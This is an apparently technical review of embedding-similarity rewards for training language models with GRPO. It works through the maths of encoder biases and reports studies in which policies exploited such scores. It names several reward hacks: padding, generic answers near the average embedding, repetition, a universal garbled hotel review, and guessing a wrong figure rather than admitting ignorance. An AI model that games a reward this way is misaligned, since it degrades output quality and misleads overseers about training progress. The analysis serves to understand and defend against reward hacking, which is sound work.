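Real encoders do not weight sentences equally, so an error in the opening would probably lower the similarity score more than the same error near the end. Harmless differences in wording can easily affect the score more than either error.

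### The limit on combinations of documents

The number of dimensions in a vector also limits which documents a query can return together. If four documents have vectors pointing north, east, south and west on a flat map, a query pointing north-east returns the north and east documents as its best matches. But no query can have the north and south documents as its two best matches, because raising its cosine with one lowers its cosine with the other. With a third dimension, the four vectors could be arranged so that any pair could be the best matches for some query.

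Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, study the general case. They ask how many numbers a vector needs so that, for every possible set of k documents out of n, some query scores all k above the rest. They also require a gap of at least 2γ between the lowest score in the set and the highest score outside it. For vectors of d numbers, this is possible only if

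$$\binom{n}{k} \le \left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^d$$

The left side is the number of different sets. The proof shows that queries for two different sets must lie at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around the query vectors do not overlap. These balls all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ, and comparing the volumes gives the bound. With a million documents and a gap of 0.2, vectors need at least 12 numbers to return every pair, 425 to return every set of 100, and 3,296 to return every set of 1,000.

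How many numbers a vector needs depends heavily on the required gap. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that if a gap of any size will do, 2k + 1 numbers are enough for any number of documents, so five would suffice for every pair. But for a million documents, this construction guarantees a gap of only about 10⁻²⁵, which is far too small for ordinary computer arithmetic.

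They also prove that a vector size proportional to k log(n/k) is necessary and sufficient for the largest possible gap. The required size grows slowly with the collection. For sets of ten, going from a million documents to a billion raises it by about 60%.

Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT to show the problem in practice. Its documents list things that people like, and each query is a question about who likes a given thing. Each of the 1,000 queries has two right answers, and these pairs of answers cover nearly all the possible pairs of 46 documents. In a collection of 50,000 documents, encoders struggled to place even 20% of the right answers among their top 100 results.

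Vector size does not explain this failure. When Weller and colleagues optimized the vectors directly, without any text, 12 numbers per vector were enough to solve the 46-document version of LIMIT. Real encoders with up to 4,096 numbers per vector could not solve it. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) likewise notes that the theory does not imply that LIMIT itself needs large vectors.

In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion on 20 datasets. They kept an encoder's document vectors fixed and searched directly for the best vector for each query. On nearly all the datasets, these vectors retrieved at least 95% of the relevant documents, while the encoders' own query vectors rarely retrieved more than half. After further training on LIMIT, Qwen3-Embedding-4B answered every training query perfectly but found only 6.8% of the right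 documents for new queries. The search used the correct answers, so it shows that good query vectors exist, but not that an encoder could learn to produce them from text.

The capacity limit has little direct importance for comparing two texts. An ordinary embedding reward compares an output with one reference, and an output identical to the reference gets the maximum cosine of 1 whatever the vector size. The theorem therefore does not explain why encoders give too little weight to negation, numbers or late passages, and larger vectors alone would probably not fix these faults. The limit could matter if a reward used one output vector to check many requirements at once, for example if that vector needed a high cosine with any chosen 100 of a million statements and a clearly lower cosine with the rest.

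## What a generator learns from a biased similarity score

A policy trained on an embedding reward learns to write whatever scores higher than its other outputs for the same prompt. The text improves only if quality causes those differences in score. Several incentives follow from the known faults of encoders and the formula for GRPO's advantages. Except where a training run is named, these are predictions from simplified models and invented examples.

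### Only differences within a group matter

Under GRPO, an encoder's high baseline is harmless in itself, because subtracting the group's mean removes anything added equally to every reward. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove for right-or-wrong rewards that such an offset does not affect the policy update, because the advantages in a group sum to zero.

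Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the effect of the narrow range of scores that comes with a high baseline. In the simplest case, a baseline of b multiplies both the distances from the mean and the standard deviation by 1 - b, so the advantages are the same whether the baseline is 0.2 or 0.8.

An offset does not cancel if it differs between outputs. If four equally good outputs score 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83 because each is a little longer than the one before, their advantages are about -1.34, -0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 would give the same advantages, so training pushes the policy towards longer outputs just as strongly, even though they are no better.

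Right-or-wrong rewards have some protection against this. If all outputs in a group are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group produces no update. Bay and Yearick calculate from the solve rates of 215,608 maths problems that this would happen in 44% of groups of eight. Cosine similarities almost never tie exactly, so when they are the reward, practically every group produces an update. If the outputs are equally good, that update consists entirely of noise and bias. The noise averages out over many groups, but a consistent bias accumulates.

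Training runs with other kinds of reward fit this account. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied image generators whose reward models gave nearly identical scores to similar images. One reward model drove its generator towards oversaturated colours. Another drove its generator towards unnaturally dark pictures, while the scores rose throughout. The researchers attribute this to dividing by a small standard deviation. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes language-model agents that earned an extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. This reward was small compared with the total, but it could dominate the advantage when it caused most of the spread within a group. Training collapsed at every setting across a tenfold range.

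Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards changes how much the group counts relative to other groups, but not which of its outputs scores highest. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this gives extra weight to questions whose outputs receive nearly equal rewards. With an embedding reward, these are the prompts where the encoder barely separates the outputs, and where bias probably makes up the largest share of the difference. TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models, has one setting that skips the division and another that uses the standard deviation of the whole batch (*TRL documentation*).

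GRPO can also affect length independently of the encoder. Its original formula divides each output's contribution by the output's number of tokens. Liu, Chen and colleagues explain that this penalizes long outputs with a negative advantage less per token than short ones, and reinforces short outputs with a positive advantage more per token than long ones. Bad outputs therefore tend to get longer and good ones shorter. If outputs grow during training on an embedding reward, the encoder's length effect may not be the only cause.

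### The value of a generic answer

A policy could ignore the prompt and always give the same answer. Let m be the average embedding of all the reference texts. An answer with embedding u scores u · m on average, so the highest average score this policy could earn is the length of m, reached when u points in the same direction as m. Gao, Xu and colleagues derived a relation that puts this length at about √S, where S is the mean pairwise cosine of the references.

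A reference text chosen at random scores only S against the others. The table compares the two scores for the texts that Jina AI measured.

| Reference texts | Random other reference (S) | Best fixed vector (√S) | Success rate needed to beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 0.254 | 0.50 | 39% |
| Abstracts | 0.343 | 0.59 | 44% |
| Blocks of ten abstracts | 0.658 | 0.81 | 63% |

The last column assumes that the policy can instead attempt a specific answer, which scores 0.9 if it succeeds and S if it fails. The attempt has the higher expected reward only if its success rate exceeds

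$$\frac{\sqrt{S}-S}{0.9-S}$$

When the references are sentences, a policy that succeeds 30% of the time would get a higher reward on average by giving the generic answer than by trying to answer correctly. A failed attempt on the right subject would usually score above S, so the true break-even success rates are probably lower. The incentive to give the generic answer is strongest for hard prompts and early in training, when the policy rarely succeeds.

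The similarity score a generic answer can get varies greatly between encoders. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, measured the length of the average embedding for 38 encoders on 100,000 English Wikipedia sentences. This length is the highest average score that any single fixed vector can get against those sentences. It ranged from 0.19 for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to 0.86 for e5-small, with 0.59 for bge-base-en-v1.5. They deliberately added encoders with high values, so the value for a typical encoder may be lower.

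The score a fixed vector can reach also depends on the kind of text. Random pairs of the Reddit comments that Liu and Shu embedded had a mean cosine of 0.520 under BGE-base, so the best fixed vector would score 0.72. Language matters less, at least for the one multilingual E5 model that Ren and colleagues tested. Its average embedding over ten languages had a cosine of 0.973 with its average for English alone.

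The policy has to write a text rather than choose a vector directly, so the strategy works only if some real text has an embedding near the direction of m. A text whose embedding has a cosine of a with that direction gets an average score of a√S. With abstracts as references, a text at a cosine of 0.8 would score 0.47, compared with 0.59 at a cosine of 1.

There may be no such text. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) notes that texts on different topics form separate clusters, so the overall average may fall outside all of them. But a policy's output depends on the prompt, so it does not need a single answer that fits all topics. References on the same subject are more alike, which raises S, so a vague overview of that subject could score higher than the table suggests.

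Some real texts are "hubs", meaning that they are among the ten nearest neighbours of unusually many other texts. Earlier research cited in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (Nielsen and Hansen, 2023) found that hubs tend to lie near the average of the data when the data form a single cluster. Nielsen and Hansen tested four widely used encoders, which produced strong hubs on a collection of newsgroup posts but much weaker ones on news articles and on questions from Yahoo Answers.

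For one encoder, some of the largest hubs were empty posts. Of the 268 empty posts, 10 were neighbours of more than 100 texts each, and 252 were neighbours of none. The empty posts probably had almost identical embeddings, so the same ten filled the neighbour lists of all the other empty posts. The result therefore does not show that an empty output would score well.

A policy can also approach the average embedding by writing about many things at once, since the embedding of a varied text is near the average of its parts. This is one reason padding might increase the reward.

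### Padding against a specific match

The averaging model from *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* gives an idea of how much padding could earn. Take the same noise ratio as in the earlier example, r = 100, but a reference of 400 tokens. Outputs that share no content with it then have these expected cosines:

| Output length (tokens) | Expected cosine |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.63 |
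| 400 | 0.80 |
| 1,600 | 0.87 |
| No limit | 0.89 |

The first quadrupling adds 0.17 and the second only 0.07.

The increase is usually smaller with real texts, because they stay on a subject. In Jina AI's measurements, replacing a sentence with an abstract raised the average cosine similarity with another abstract by 0.067. Even an increase of that size would decide the ranking in a group whose scores otherwise differ by 0.01.

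Padding also dilutes any specific match with the reference. Take an output that begins as one passage with a cosine of h with the reference, and add unrelated passages until there are K in total. If the encoder weights all passages equally and every unrelated pair has a cosine of S, the new score is

$$\frac{h+(K-1)S}{\sqrt{K+K(K-1)S}}$$

The table uses Jina AI's average for abstracts, S = 0.343.

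| Score before padding | 1 passage added | 4 added | 9 added | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

The scores in every row approach √S, the score of the best fixed vector. Heavy padding therefore raises the score of an output that starts below √S and lowers the score of one that starts above it. If a group contains a good answer, training favours that answer, because its score of 0.90 is higher than any that padding can reach. If the policy never gets near the reference, the padded outputs score highest in the group, and training reinforces padding. The incentive to pad is therefore strongest on the prompts where the policy's answers are furthest from the reference.

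Light padding can help even a good answer. Many encoders give late text less weight, so an unrelated ending might count for only a fraction ε as much as the answer before it. The score is then

$$\frac{h+\varepsilon S}{\sqrt{1+2\varepsilon S+\varepsilon^2}}$$

For small ε, this exceeds h by about εS(1 - h), which is positive for any imperfect match when S is positive. The ending pulls the output's vector slightly towards the direction that all texts, including the reference, share. With ε = 0.1, a score of 0.80 rises to 0.803 and a score of 0.60 to 0.611. GRPO could still turn a gain of 0.003 into a large advantage if the outputs in the group otherwise scored the same.

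Jina AI expects no length effect from joining copies of the same document, which is consistent with the averaging model. Within the range of lengths that an encoder was trained on, a policy should therefore gain more by padding its text with digressions and general remarks than by repeating itself.

### Text that the encoder overlooks

Text beyond the encoder's window does not affect the reward, but training still changes it, because GRPO gives every token in an output the same advantage. If the encoder reads only 512 tokens and these score well, the update also makes the following tokens more likely, whatever they contain. Over many groups these effects should roughly cancel, unless a certain kind of ending tends to follow good openings. The reward does not encourage the policy to keep the text past the window accurate or coherent, or to stop writing. But the window does limit the reward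 for padding. In the averaging model with the 400-token reference, unrelated text can score at most 0.82, because the encoder reads only its first 512 tokens.

Within the window, improving the opening should raise the score more than improving the end, since most encoders give early text more weight. The same bias affects the embedding of the reference. With an extreme encoder such as mGTE on German text, a policy might get a high reward by matching the first third of the reference and writing almost anything afterwards. In a milder case, outputs would begin by restating the subject in the style of the reference and become sloppier later on.

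A false statement can lower the similarity score very little. Under equal weighting, negating one sentence in a paragraph of ten lowers the cosine by about 0.0004. If harmless differences in wording make scores vary normally with a standard deviation of 0.01, a true output scores higher than a comparable false one about 51% of the time. Replacing the sentence with a different one on the same subject lowers the cosine by about 0.009, and the true output then scores higher about 74% of the time.

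Over thousands of groups, even a 51% success rate adds up to some pressure towards truth. But consistent biases also add up, and the 0.067 increase in similarity that Jina AI measured for extra length is more than 150 times the drop caused by the negation. If longer outputs also contain more errors, the reward for length could easily outweigh the penalty for the errors.

An embedding reward is also likely to favour guessing over admitting ignorance. If the reference gives a company's revenue, an output with the wrong figure shares its subject, structure and nearly all its words, while "I don't know" shares almost nothing with it. Changing a number changes the vector very little, so the wrong answer would score higher, though how much higher would depend on the encoder.

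### When the reward is for being different

A diversity reward is higher when an output has a low cosine with the other outputs for the same prompt, so the length effect now favors shorter outputs. In the averaging model, four unrelated outputs of 400 tokens have an average distance (1 minus the cosine) of 0.20 from one another. Shortening one of them to 100 tokens raises its distance from the others to 0.37, which nearly doubles its reward even though its content is no more original.

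The reward is also less sensitive to differences between long outputs. In this model, two unrelated texts are 0.50 apart at 100 tokens but only 0.06 apart at 1,600 tokens. A group of long stories with unrelated plots could therefore receive a lower diversity score than a group of short, similar ones.

Besides being brief, a policy could earn this reward by keeping its answer and adding irrelevant text. Outputs for the same prompt usually start out similar, and unrelated text lowers a high cosine. In the padding table, the cosine between two passages drops from 0.90 to 0.76 after one of them gains an unrelated passage of equal length. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) reports this exploit in a real training run.

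Other designers have taken precautions. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) rewards an output for its distance from the nearest other output in the group, but only if the output's quality exceeds a threshold. It also penalizes excessive length, the wrong language and broken formatting. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026), which trains a model to rewrite texts, measures distances only between rewrites that fulfil the task.

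In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) consider measures of lexical and semantic diversity vulnerable to reward hacking and use them only for evaluation. Their reward is based on the variety of genres, styles, tones and names in a group of stories. They also set the quality score to -1 for critically flawed outputs, so that the policy can't gain reward from trivially short or malformed text.

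GRPO causes a further problem with diversity rewards. Subtracting the group mean is harmless when each reward depends on one output alone, but here an unusual output also raises the rewards of the others. With two outputs per prompt, both have the same distance from each other and receive the same bonus, so the subtraction removes it completely. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove that for groups of K outputs, GRPO keeps only this fraction of a pairwise diversity bonus:

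$$\frac{K-2}{2(K-1)}$$

The fraction is 0 for two outputs, 1/3 for four and 3/7 for eight, and it never reaches one half. The length bias enters through the same distances, so it shrinks by the same fraction, and the diversity reward becomes weaker but no less biased.

Gao, Shi and colleagues tested the theory on survey questions, using a reward meant to make a model's answers as varied as real people's. With groups of two, GRPO instead made the model concentrate on the majority answer. The model's squared error against the human answers rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. This reward compared chosen answers rather than embeddings, but the same mathematics applies to any symmetric measure of distance.

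### Training and picking the best of n samples

The cosine can also select outputs without any training, if a user samples n answers to a prompt from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. This favours the same generic, padded or misleading answers, but the damage is limited. An answer must be among the n samples to be chosen, so selection can multiply its probability by at most n. If a model writes some exploit once in a million answers, picking the best of 16 produces it at most 16 times in a million.

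Training has no such limit, because each update starts from the policy the previous one produced. An output whose probability doubles twenty times becomes about a million times more likely. The generator can also learn the exploit gradually. One extra sentence earns a slightly higher score and becomes common, and later outputs can add a second.

Training can also raise the score more than picking the best of n samples does. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best of 16 samples is on average about 0.018 above the mean. Training can move the mean itself, so the policy may end up writing texts that the original model almost never produced. A best-of-n test can reveal which biases a score rewards, but it will understate how much training could amplify them.

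### What the KL penalty limits

The KL penalty discourages a policy from moving away from a reference model. Hugging Face describes a version that reduces each output's reward by β times the divergence. If the reference model shows some behaviour with probability p, a policy that always shows it has a divergence of at least ln(1/p), so the minimum penalty is larger for behaviours that were rarer before. The table gives the increase in average reward that would offset this minimum penalty.

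| Original frequency | Divergence | Gain needed, β = 0.1 | Gain needed, β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2.3 | 0.23 | 0.002 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.69 | 0.007 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 1.38 | 0.014 |

Smaller gains are enough to change the model's behaviour partially. The penalty is therefore better at preventing gibberish, which an ordinary model almost never writes, than padding and vague overviews, which it often writes. The lower value of β appears in an example Hugging Face configuration for training a model to reason. At that setting, a gain of 0.067 from extra length would offset the penalty on even the rarest behaviour in the table.

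The standard form of GRPO weakens the penalty further. It divides the rewards by their standard deviation but applies the KL penalty separately, without dividing it. If the standard deviation is 0.01, every difference in reward counts 100 times as much relative to the penalty, so the gains in the table shrink by about the same factor.

*On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) reports that many implementations set β, the weight of the KL penalty, to 0, and Unsloth's *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation* lists 0 as the default. Liu, Chen and colleagues explain why this can be reasonable. The penalty is meant to keep a policy close to the outputs on which a learned reward model is accurate, but a rule that checks a maths answer stays accurate when the policy changes. This argument for dropping the penalty does not apply to embedding rewards, because an encoder is a learned model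 and its scores may become less reliable on unfamiliar text.

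## What happened when generators were trained on embedding scores

Training on an embedding reward has usually improved both the text and the score when outputs were short. But it has also led to long, repetitive translations, and to synthetic abstracts that resembled real ones more closely but were less useful. Most runs capped outputs at about 1,000 tokens or fewer, so they provide little evidence about longer outputs, where encoders are least reliable.

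### Short outputs with a reference text

Plashchinsky used GPT-2 as the policy and texts by the stronger GPT-4o-mini as references. The reward was the cosine similarity between the output and the reference, raised to the fourth power. The vectors came from Numberbatch, a collection of word vectors, for tasks with one- or two-word answers, and from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large for tasks with whole sentences. The table gives the approximate average reward late in training, and the cosine that would earn this reward if all outputs scored the same.

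| Task | Average reward | Equivalent cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the opposite of a word | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.91 to 0.95 |
| Naming a word's category | 0.35 to 0.5 | 0.77 to 0.84 |
| Copying a sentence | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.88 to 0.95 |
| Rewriting a happy sentence as a sad one | 0.4 | 0.80 |

An exact copy would earn a reward of 1, so the policy was still making mistakes on the copying task.

On the rewriting task, the reward jumped to about 0.4 early in training and then stopped rising. The policy's entropy, a measure of how much its choices vary, fell almost to zero. Plashchinsky suggests that the policy quickly found a family of negative sentences that scored well and kept using them. The policy may have given nearly the same answer to every prompt, but low entropy does not prove this, because a policy can have a different fixed answer for each prompt.

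The score also doesn't show whether the sentences were sad, and Plashchinsky did not have people rate the outputs. One example in GPT-4o-mini's instructions turns "I feel excited about today" into "I feel empty today". These sentences share most of their words, and encoders often give contradictory sentences high scores, so a policy that left the mood unchanged might have earned a good part of the reward.

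*Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* compares an embedding reward with ordinary supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce reference texts word for word. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a general language model, to translate between Tibetan and Chinese and to write headlines for Tibetan news. Outputs were limited to 256 tokens. After brief supervised training on 5,000 examples, they continued with GRPO on about 90,000 translations or 15,000 headlines. They used a Tibetan-capable encoder that they had adapted on Chinese-Tibetan sentence pairs. The reward was 1.5 times the thresholded similarity, plus 1 if the output did not mix languages.

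| Measure | Brief supervised training | Embedding reward added | Full supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, word overlap (BLEU) | 0.395 | 0.452 | 0.601 |
| Translation, embedding similarity | 0.559 | 0.716 | 0.828 |
| Headlines, word overlap (ROUGE-L) | 0.220 | 0.253 | 0.310 |
| Headlines, embedding similarity | 0.577 | 0.640 | 0.650 |

Training on the embedding reward improved every measure, but full supervised training scored higher still, even on embedding similarity. The policy's translation score was therefore well below what supervised training achieved. Because this run did not optimize the reward very far, the lack of obvious exploits is only weak evidence that the reward is robust.

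GPT-5.2, as the judge, preferred translations from the fully supervised model in 59% of comparisons and those from the model trained with the embedding reward in 34%. For headlines, where many different answers can be good, it preferred the embedding-trained model's output by 51% to 35%.

The embedding reward also did less damage to the model's other abilities. After translation training, the policy averaged 47.0 on a Chinese reading test, compared with 41.8 after full supervised training. Supervised training used a learning rate 40 times as high and three passes through the data instead of one, which may explain part of the difference. But both models had moved about equally far from the original, as measured by average KL divergence on Chinese text.

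The researchers checked the script of each output because a multilingual encoder might reward text that mixes languages. They report that without the check, the policy often mixed Tibetan and Chinese. The run for which they give figures combined the embedding score with BLEU and left out the check. Its outputs had an average similarity of 0.23, compared with 0.62 when the check was added. A successful exploit would have raised the similarity, so if the same encoder measured it, the mixed output looks more like a breakdown in training than a way to earn a high score.

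Benechehab, El Hili and colleagues (2026) report a stronger result in *Embedding distance as a reward signal can replace verifiers for LLM reasoning*. Their reward is a weighted distance between the embeddings of a model's answer and the labelled answer. On a reasoning task, training with this reward matched training with a reward that had access to the ground truth. On such tasks, researchers can check whether a better embedding score means more right answers. Essays and explanations have no equally simple check, so the result may not carry over to them.

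### Longer answers and their judges

In the experiments by Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5 models answered open questions and followed instructions in up to 1,024 tokens. The answers in the datasets averaged 185 words. The researchers trained the models with GRPO on four different rewards:

- ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that the output and the reference have in common.
- BERTScore matches each token's vector with the most similar one in the other text.
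- PrefBERT, their own scorer, reads the output and the reference together and predicts a quality rating.
- GRM-llama-3B, a much larger network trained on people's preferences, scores the output without a reference.

GPT-4 rated all the models on a scale of 1 to 5. Four of the researchers also rated the larger models' answers to 150 prompts, without knowing which model had written each answer.

| Reward | GPT-4's rating, 1.5B model | GPT-4's rating, 3B model | People's rating, 3B model | Words per answer, 3B model |
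|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| GRM-llama-3B | 3.79 | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |

Training on BERTScore made the smaller model much worse. The share of its answers that GPT-4 rated 4 or higher fell from 39% to 6.5%. People rated 38% of the larger model's answers 4 or higher before training and 41% after, a difference too small to mean much with 150 prompts. Training on PrefBERT instead raised the share to 51%.

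The larger models trained on BERTScore and ROUGE-L tended to give generic answers. When a prompt asked them to categorize machine learning, natural language processing and robotics, they often defined each term instead. Li and colleagues suspect that these rewards varied too little to guide the training.

This experiment is only indirect evidence about embedding rewards that use one vector per text. BERTScore compares tokens, so it has no pooling step to bring long texts closer together. The answers became slightly shorter, which is consistent with this. PrefBERT is not a cosine score either, and its success suggests that ratings add information missing from similarity to a reference.

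The GRM reward favoured length so strongly that by step 60 the policy was writing the maximum of 1,024 tokens. GPT-4 gave the resulting answers the highest average rating of any trained model, but people rated them below the starting model's answers and complained that they were too long. This disagreement matters for every study that uses a language model as the judge.

*Shaping Explanations* relied on such judges. Its researchers trained an Italian version of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to explain the answers to questions from medical school entrance exams. They first trained it on textbooks and worked examples, then ran 1,000 steps of GRPO with six outputs per prompt. A 600-million-parameter Qwen3 encoder provided the similarity reward:

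$$R_{\text{sim}} = 4\,[\cos(u, g) - \cos(u, v)]$$

Here u is the embedding of the output, g is the embedding of the reference explanation, and v is the average embedding of a random set of texts from the dataset. The researchers subtracted the cosine between u and v because explanations in general scored high against one another. An output with a cosine of 0.85 to its reference and 0.70 to the average would earn 0.6. The policy could also earn 1 point each for the right answer, the right format and a non-empty block of reasoning.

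Three language models compared the explanations in pairs, and the researchers turned the results into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use.

| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Embedding reward | 1554 |
| Embedding reward and ROUGE-L | 1542 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 1507 |
| Textbook and supervised training only | 1485 |
| Reward from a language model judge | 1481 |
| Baseline | 1467 |

On the usual Elo scale, the 47-point lead over ROUGE-L means winning about 57% of comparisons, and the 88-point lead over the baseline means about 62%. Accuracy was the same, 0.58, with the embedding reward, ROUGE-L and the language model judge, up from 0.465 for the baseline. The equal accuracy is unsurprising, because each run also included the separate point for a right answer.

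The study reports no output lengths, and its comparisons did not control for length. The judges were told to consider soundness, clarity, completeness and focus, but they might still have preferred longer explanations, as GPT-4 appears to have done in the experiments by Li and colleagues. Part of the embedding reward's lead could therefore come from length. The study also has no run with the plain cosine as the reward, so it cannot show whether the policy would have drifted towards generic explanations without the subtraction.

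### Length and repetition

The clearest case of an embedding reward leading to longer text comes from machine translation. In *Beyond BLEU*, Wieting, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2019) trained systems to translate Czech, German, Russian and Turkish into English. Their encoder averaged fixed word and subword vectors, which they had trained contrastively on 16.8 million paraphrase pairs. Like GRPO, their training method, minimum risk training, generates several candidates (here eight) and shifts probability towards those with higher scores.

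In initial experiments that used the cosine alone as the reward, the systems learned to write long sentences, often by repeating words. Repeating a whole text leaves its average vector unchanged, but repeating only some of its words changes it. Suppose a reference contains two near-synonyms, each with the vector (1, 0), and another word with the vector (0, 1). A translation containing one of the near-synonyms and the other word has a cosine of 0.95 with the reference. Repeating the near-synonym raises the cosine to 1.

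Wieting and colleagues first penalized only translations that were longer than the reference, but this favoured short ones. They then penalized any difference in length:

$$\text{reward} = \cos \times \left(e^{\,1-\text{longer}/\text{shorter}}\right)^{0.25}$$

"Longer" and "shorter" are the lengths of the longer and shorter text. A translation twice as long as its reference gets a reward of 78% of its cosine similarity, so a cosine of 0.90 becomes a reward of 0.70. A translation 10% longer than its reference gets about 98%.

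With this penalty, the embedding reward produced better translations than training on BLEU, even as measured by BLEU. For German, BLEU rose from 27.5 before this stage to 27.9 with the BLEU reward and 28.6 with the embedding reward. Human translators also gave the embedding-trained systems the highest ratings for Czech, German and Russian.

In Turkish, repetition remained a significant problem despite the penalty. The Turkish system had started with the lowest BLEU score, 14.5, and the researchers suspect that the reward needs a minimum level of translation quality to work well. This is consistent with the averaging model, in which padding raises the score most when an output is far from its reference. The penalty limits only the total length, so a system could still replace missing words with repeated ones.

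Longer outputs can have causes other than a fault in the encoder. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes two training runs that used a reward without embeddings to make a model's critiques more similar to human ones. One run rewarded recall, the share of human points that the model's critiques covered. The model learned to write too many critiques, and its benchmark results got worse.

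The other run used F1, which also penalizes points that people had not made. Late in training, the model still wrote extremely long responses that repeated identical critiques. Its similarity reward rose while its reward for reaching the right verdict fell. A model can thus learn to write more whenever the scoring method rewards extra text.

### Universal and typical texts

In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained translation systems on several automatic metrics and found texts that scored well against any reference. One of these metrics, BLEURT, is a BERT-type network trained on ratings to score a translation against a reference.

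After an English-to-German system was trained on BLEURT, its BLEURT score rose by 15% while its BLEU score fell to zero. The system had learned to translate many different inputs as the same garbled German hotel review, which praises the hotel's location and staff. Two nearly identical versions of the review made up 1,075 of its 3,003 test translations. The review scored 0.87 on BLEURT against the reference "123" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you".

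The training data for translation contained many hotel reviews, so the system could easily produce one. The researchers think BLEURT did not penalize the text because its own training data came from similar sources. A KL penalty would do little to discourage text so similar to the training data.

Another metric, BARTScore, scores a text using the probabilities that a language model assigns to it. A German-to-English system trained on BARTScore produced strings of "Mallorca!". For one version of the metric, the researchers also found endings that could be added to a correct translation without lowering its score. In contrast, training on BERTScore was stable, and scores on the other metrics held steady or sometimes improved.

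None of these metrics is the cosine of two pooled embeddings, so the hotel review does not prove that an encoder also has a universal text. The warning applies more directly to learned scorers such as PrefBERT, which work much like BLEURT.

An embedding reward can also favour generic text because of how it is defined. In *DP-RFT*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) wanted a policy to imitate private documents without reading them. The similarity reward for an output is its average cosine with all the private documents. This score is highest when the output's embedding points in the same direction as the documents' average embedding, regardless of the prompt.

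The researchers expected reward hacking, so they had GPT-4o rate how well each output followed its prompt and gave the policy no reward if the rating was too low. For medical abstracts and news articles, they also gave no reward if the output's length differed too much from the length stated in the prompt. To protect privacy, in most runs they added random noise to the similarity scores and capped each document's contribution.

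They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, using gte-Qwen2-1.5B as the encoder. To test whether the synthetic texts were useful, they trained GPT-2 and a small BERT network on 2,000 of them and measured how often these models correctly predicted the next token of real documents. The table gives the results for medical abstracts of up to 512 tokens.

| Source of the abstracts | Mean similarity to real abstracts | GPT-2 accuracy (%) | BERT accuracy (%) |
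|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.44 | 33.0 | 16.9 |
| Trained with checks, no noise | 0.47 | 38.3 | 17.5 |
| Trained with checks, least noise | 0.49 | 37.4 | 17.8 |
| Trained with checks, medium noise | 0.51 | 37.2 | 17.3 |
| Trained with checks, most noise | 0.52 | 36.8 | 16.8 |
| Trained without checks or noise | 0.56 | 36.9 | 16.3 |
| Real abstracts | 0.54 | 40.3 | 20.8 |

Removing the checks raised the similarity from 0.47 to 0.56 and lowered both accuracies. The synthetic abstracts were then closer to the real ones, on average, than the real ones were to each other. This would be expected if the policy was moving towards the average abstract. These synthetic abstracts were less useful for the small BERT network than abstracts from the untrained policy.

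The comparison does not isolate the effect of generic writing because it removed the prompt check and the length check together. The policy could have gained from a change in length, content or both. The runs with noise show a similar trade-off between similarity and accuracy, but noise alone could lower accuracy.

Xu and colleagues also tried a stronger KL penalty in preliminary experiments, but it did not solve the problem and made the policy less likely to learn to write like the real documents. A better encoder helped when the checks were in place. The BERT network's accuracy rose from 16.9% to 17.5% and then 18.5% as the encoder grew from 0.5 to 1.5 and then 7 billion parameters.

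*POPri* (2025) uses the same average cosine to score several synthetic texts, then trains the generator to prefer a high-scoring text to a low-scoring one, a method called Direct Preference Optimization. An earlier method counted how often each synthetic text was the nearest neighbour of a private one. *POPri* found that replacing this count with the average cosine was critical to its performance. A reward that favours typical texts can therefore still be useful, at least when the original generator's texts are far from typical of the collection.

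### Outputs of more than 1,000 tokens

Xu and colleagues also trained policies to write chat logs and meeting transcripts of up to 2,048 tokens. The real documents averaged about 2,800 tokens. The table compares the trained policies with an untrained one and with Aug-PE, a method that repeatedly prompts an untrained model and keeps the texts closest to the private documents. All results are for runs without privacy noise.

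| Source of the texts | Chat logs: similarity | Chat logs: GPT-2 accuracy (%) | Transcripts: similarity | Transcripts: GPT-2 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 0.27 | 33.0 | 0.32 | 24.0 |
| Aug-PE | 0.24 | 42.4 | 0.34 | 32.6 |
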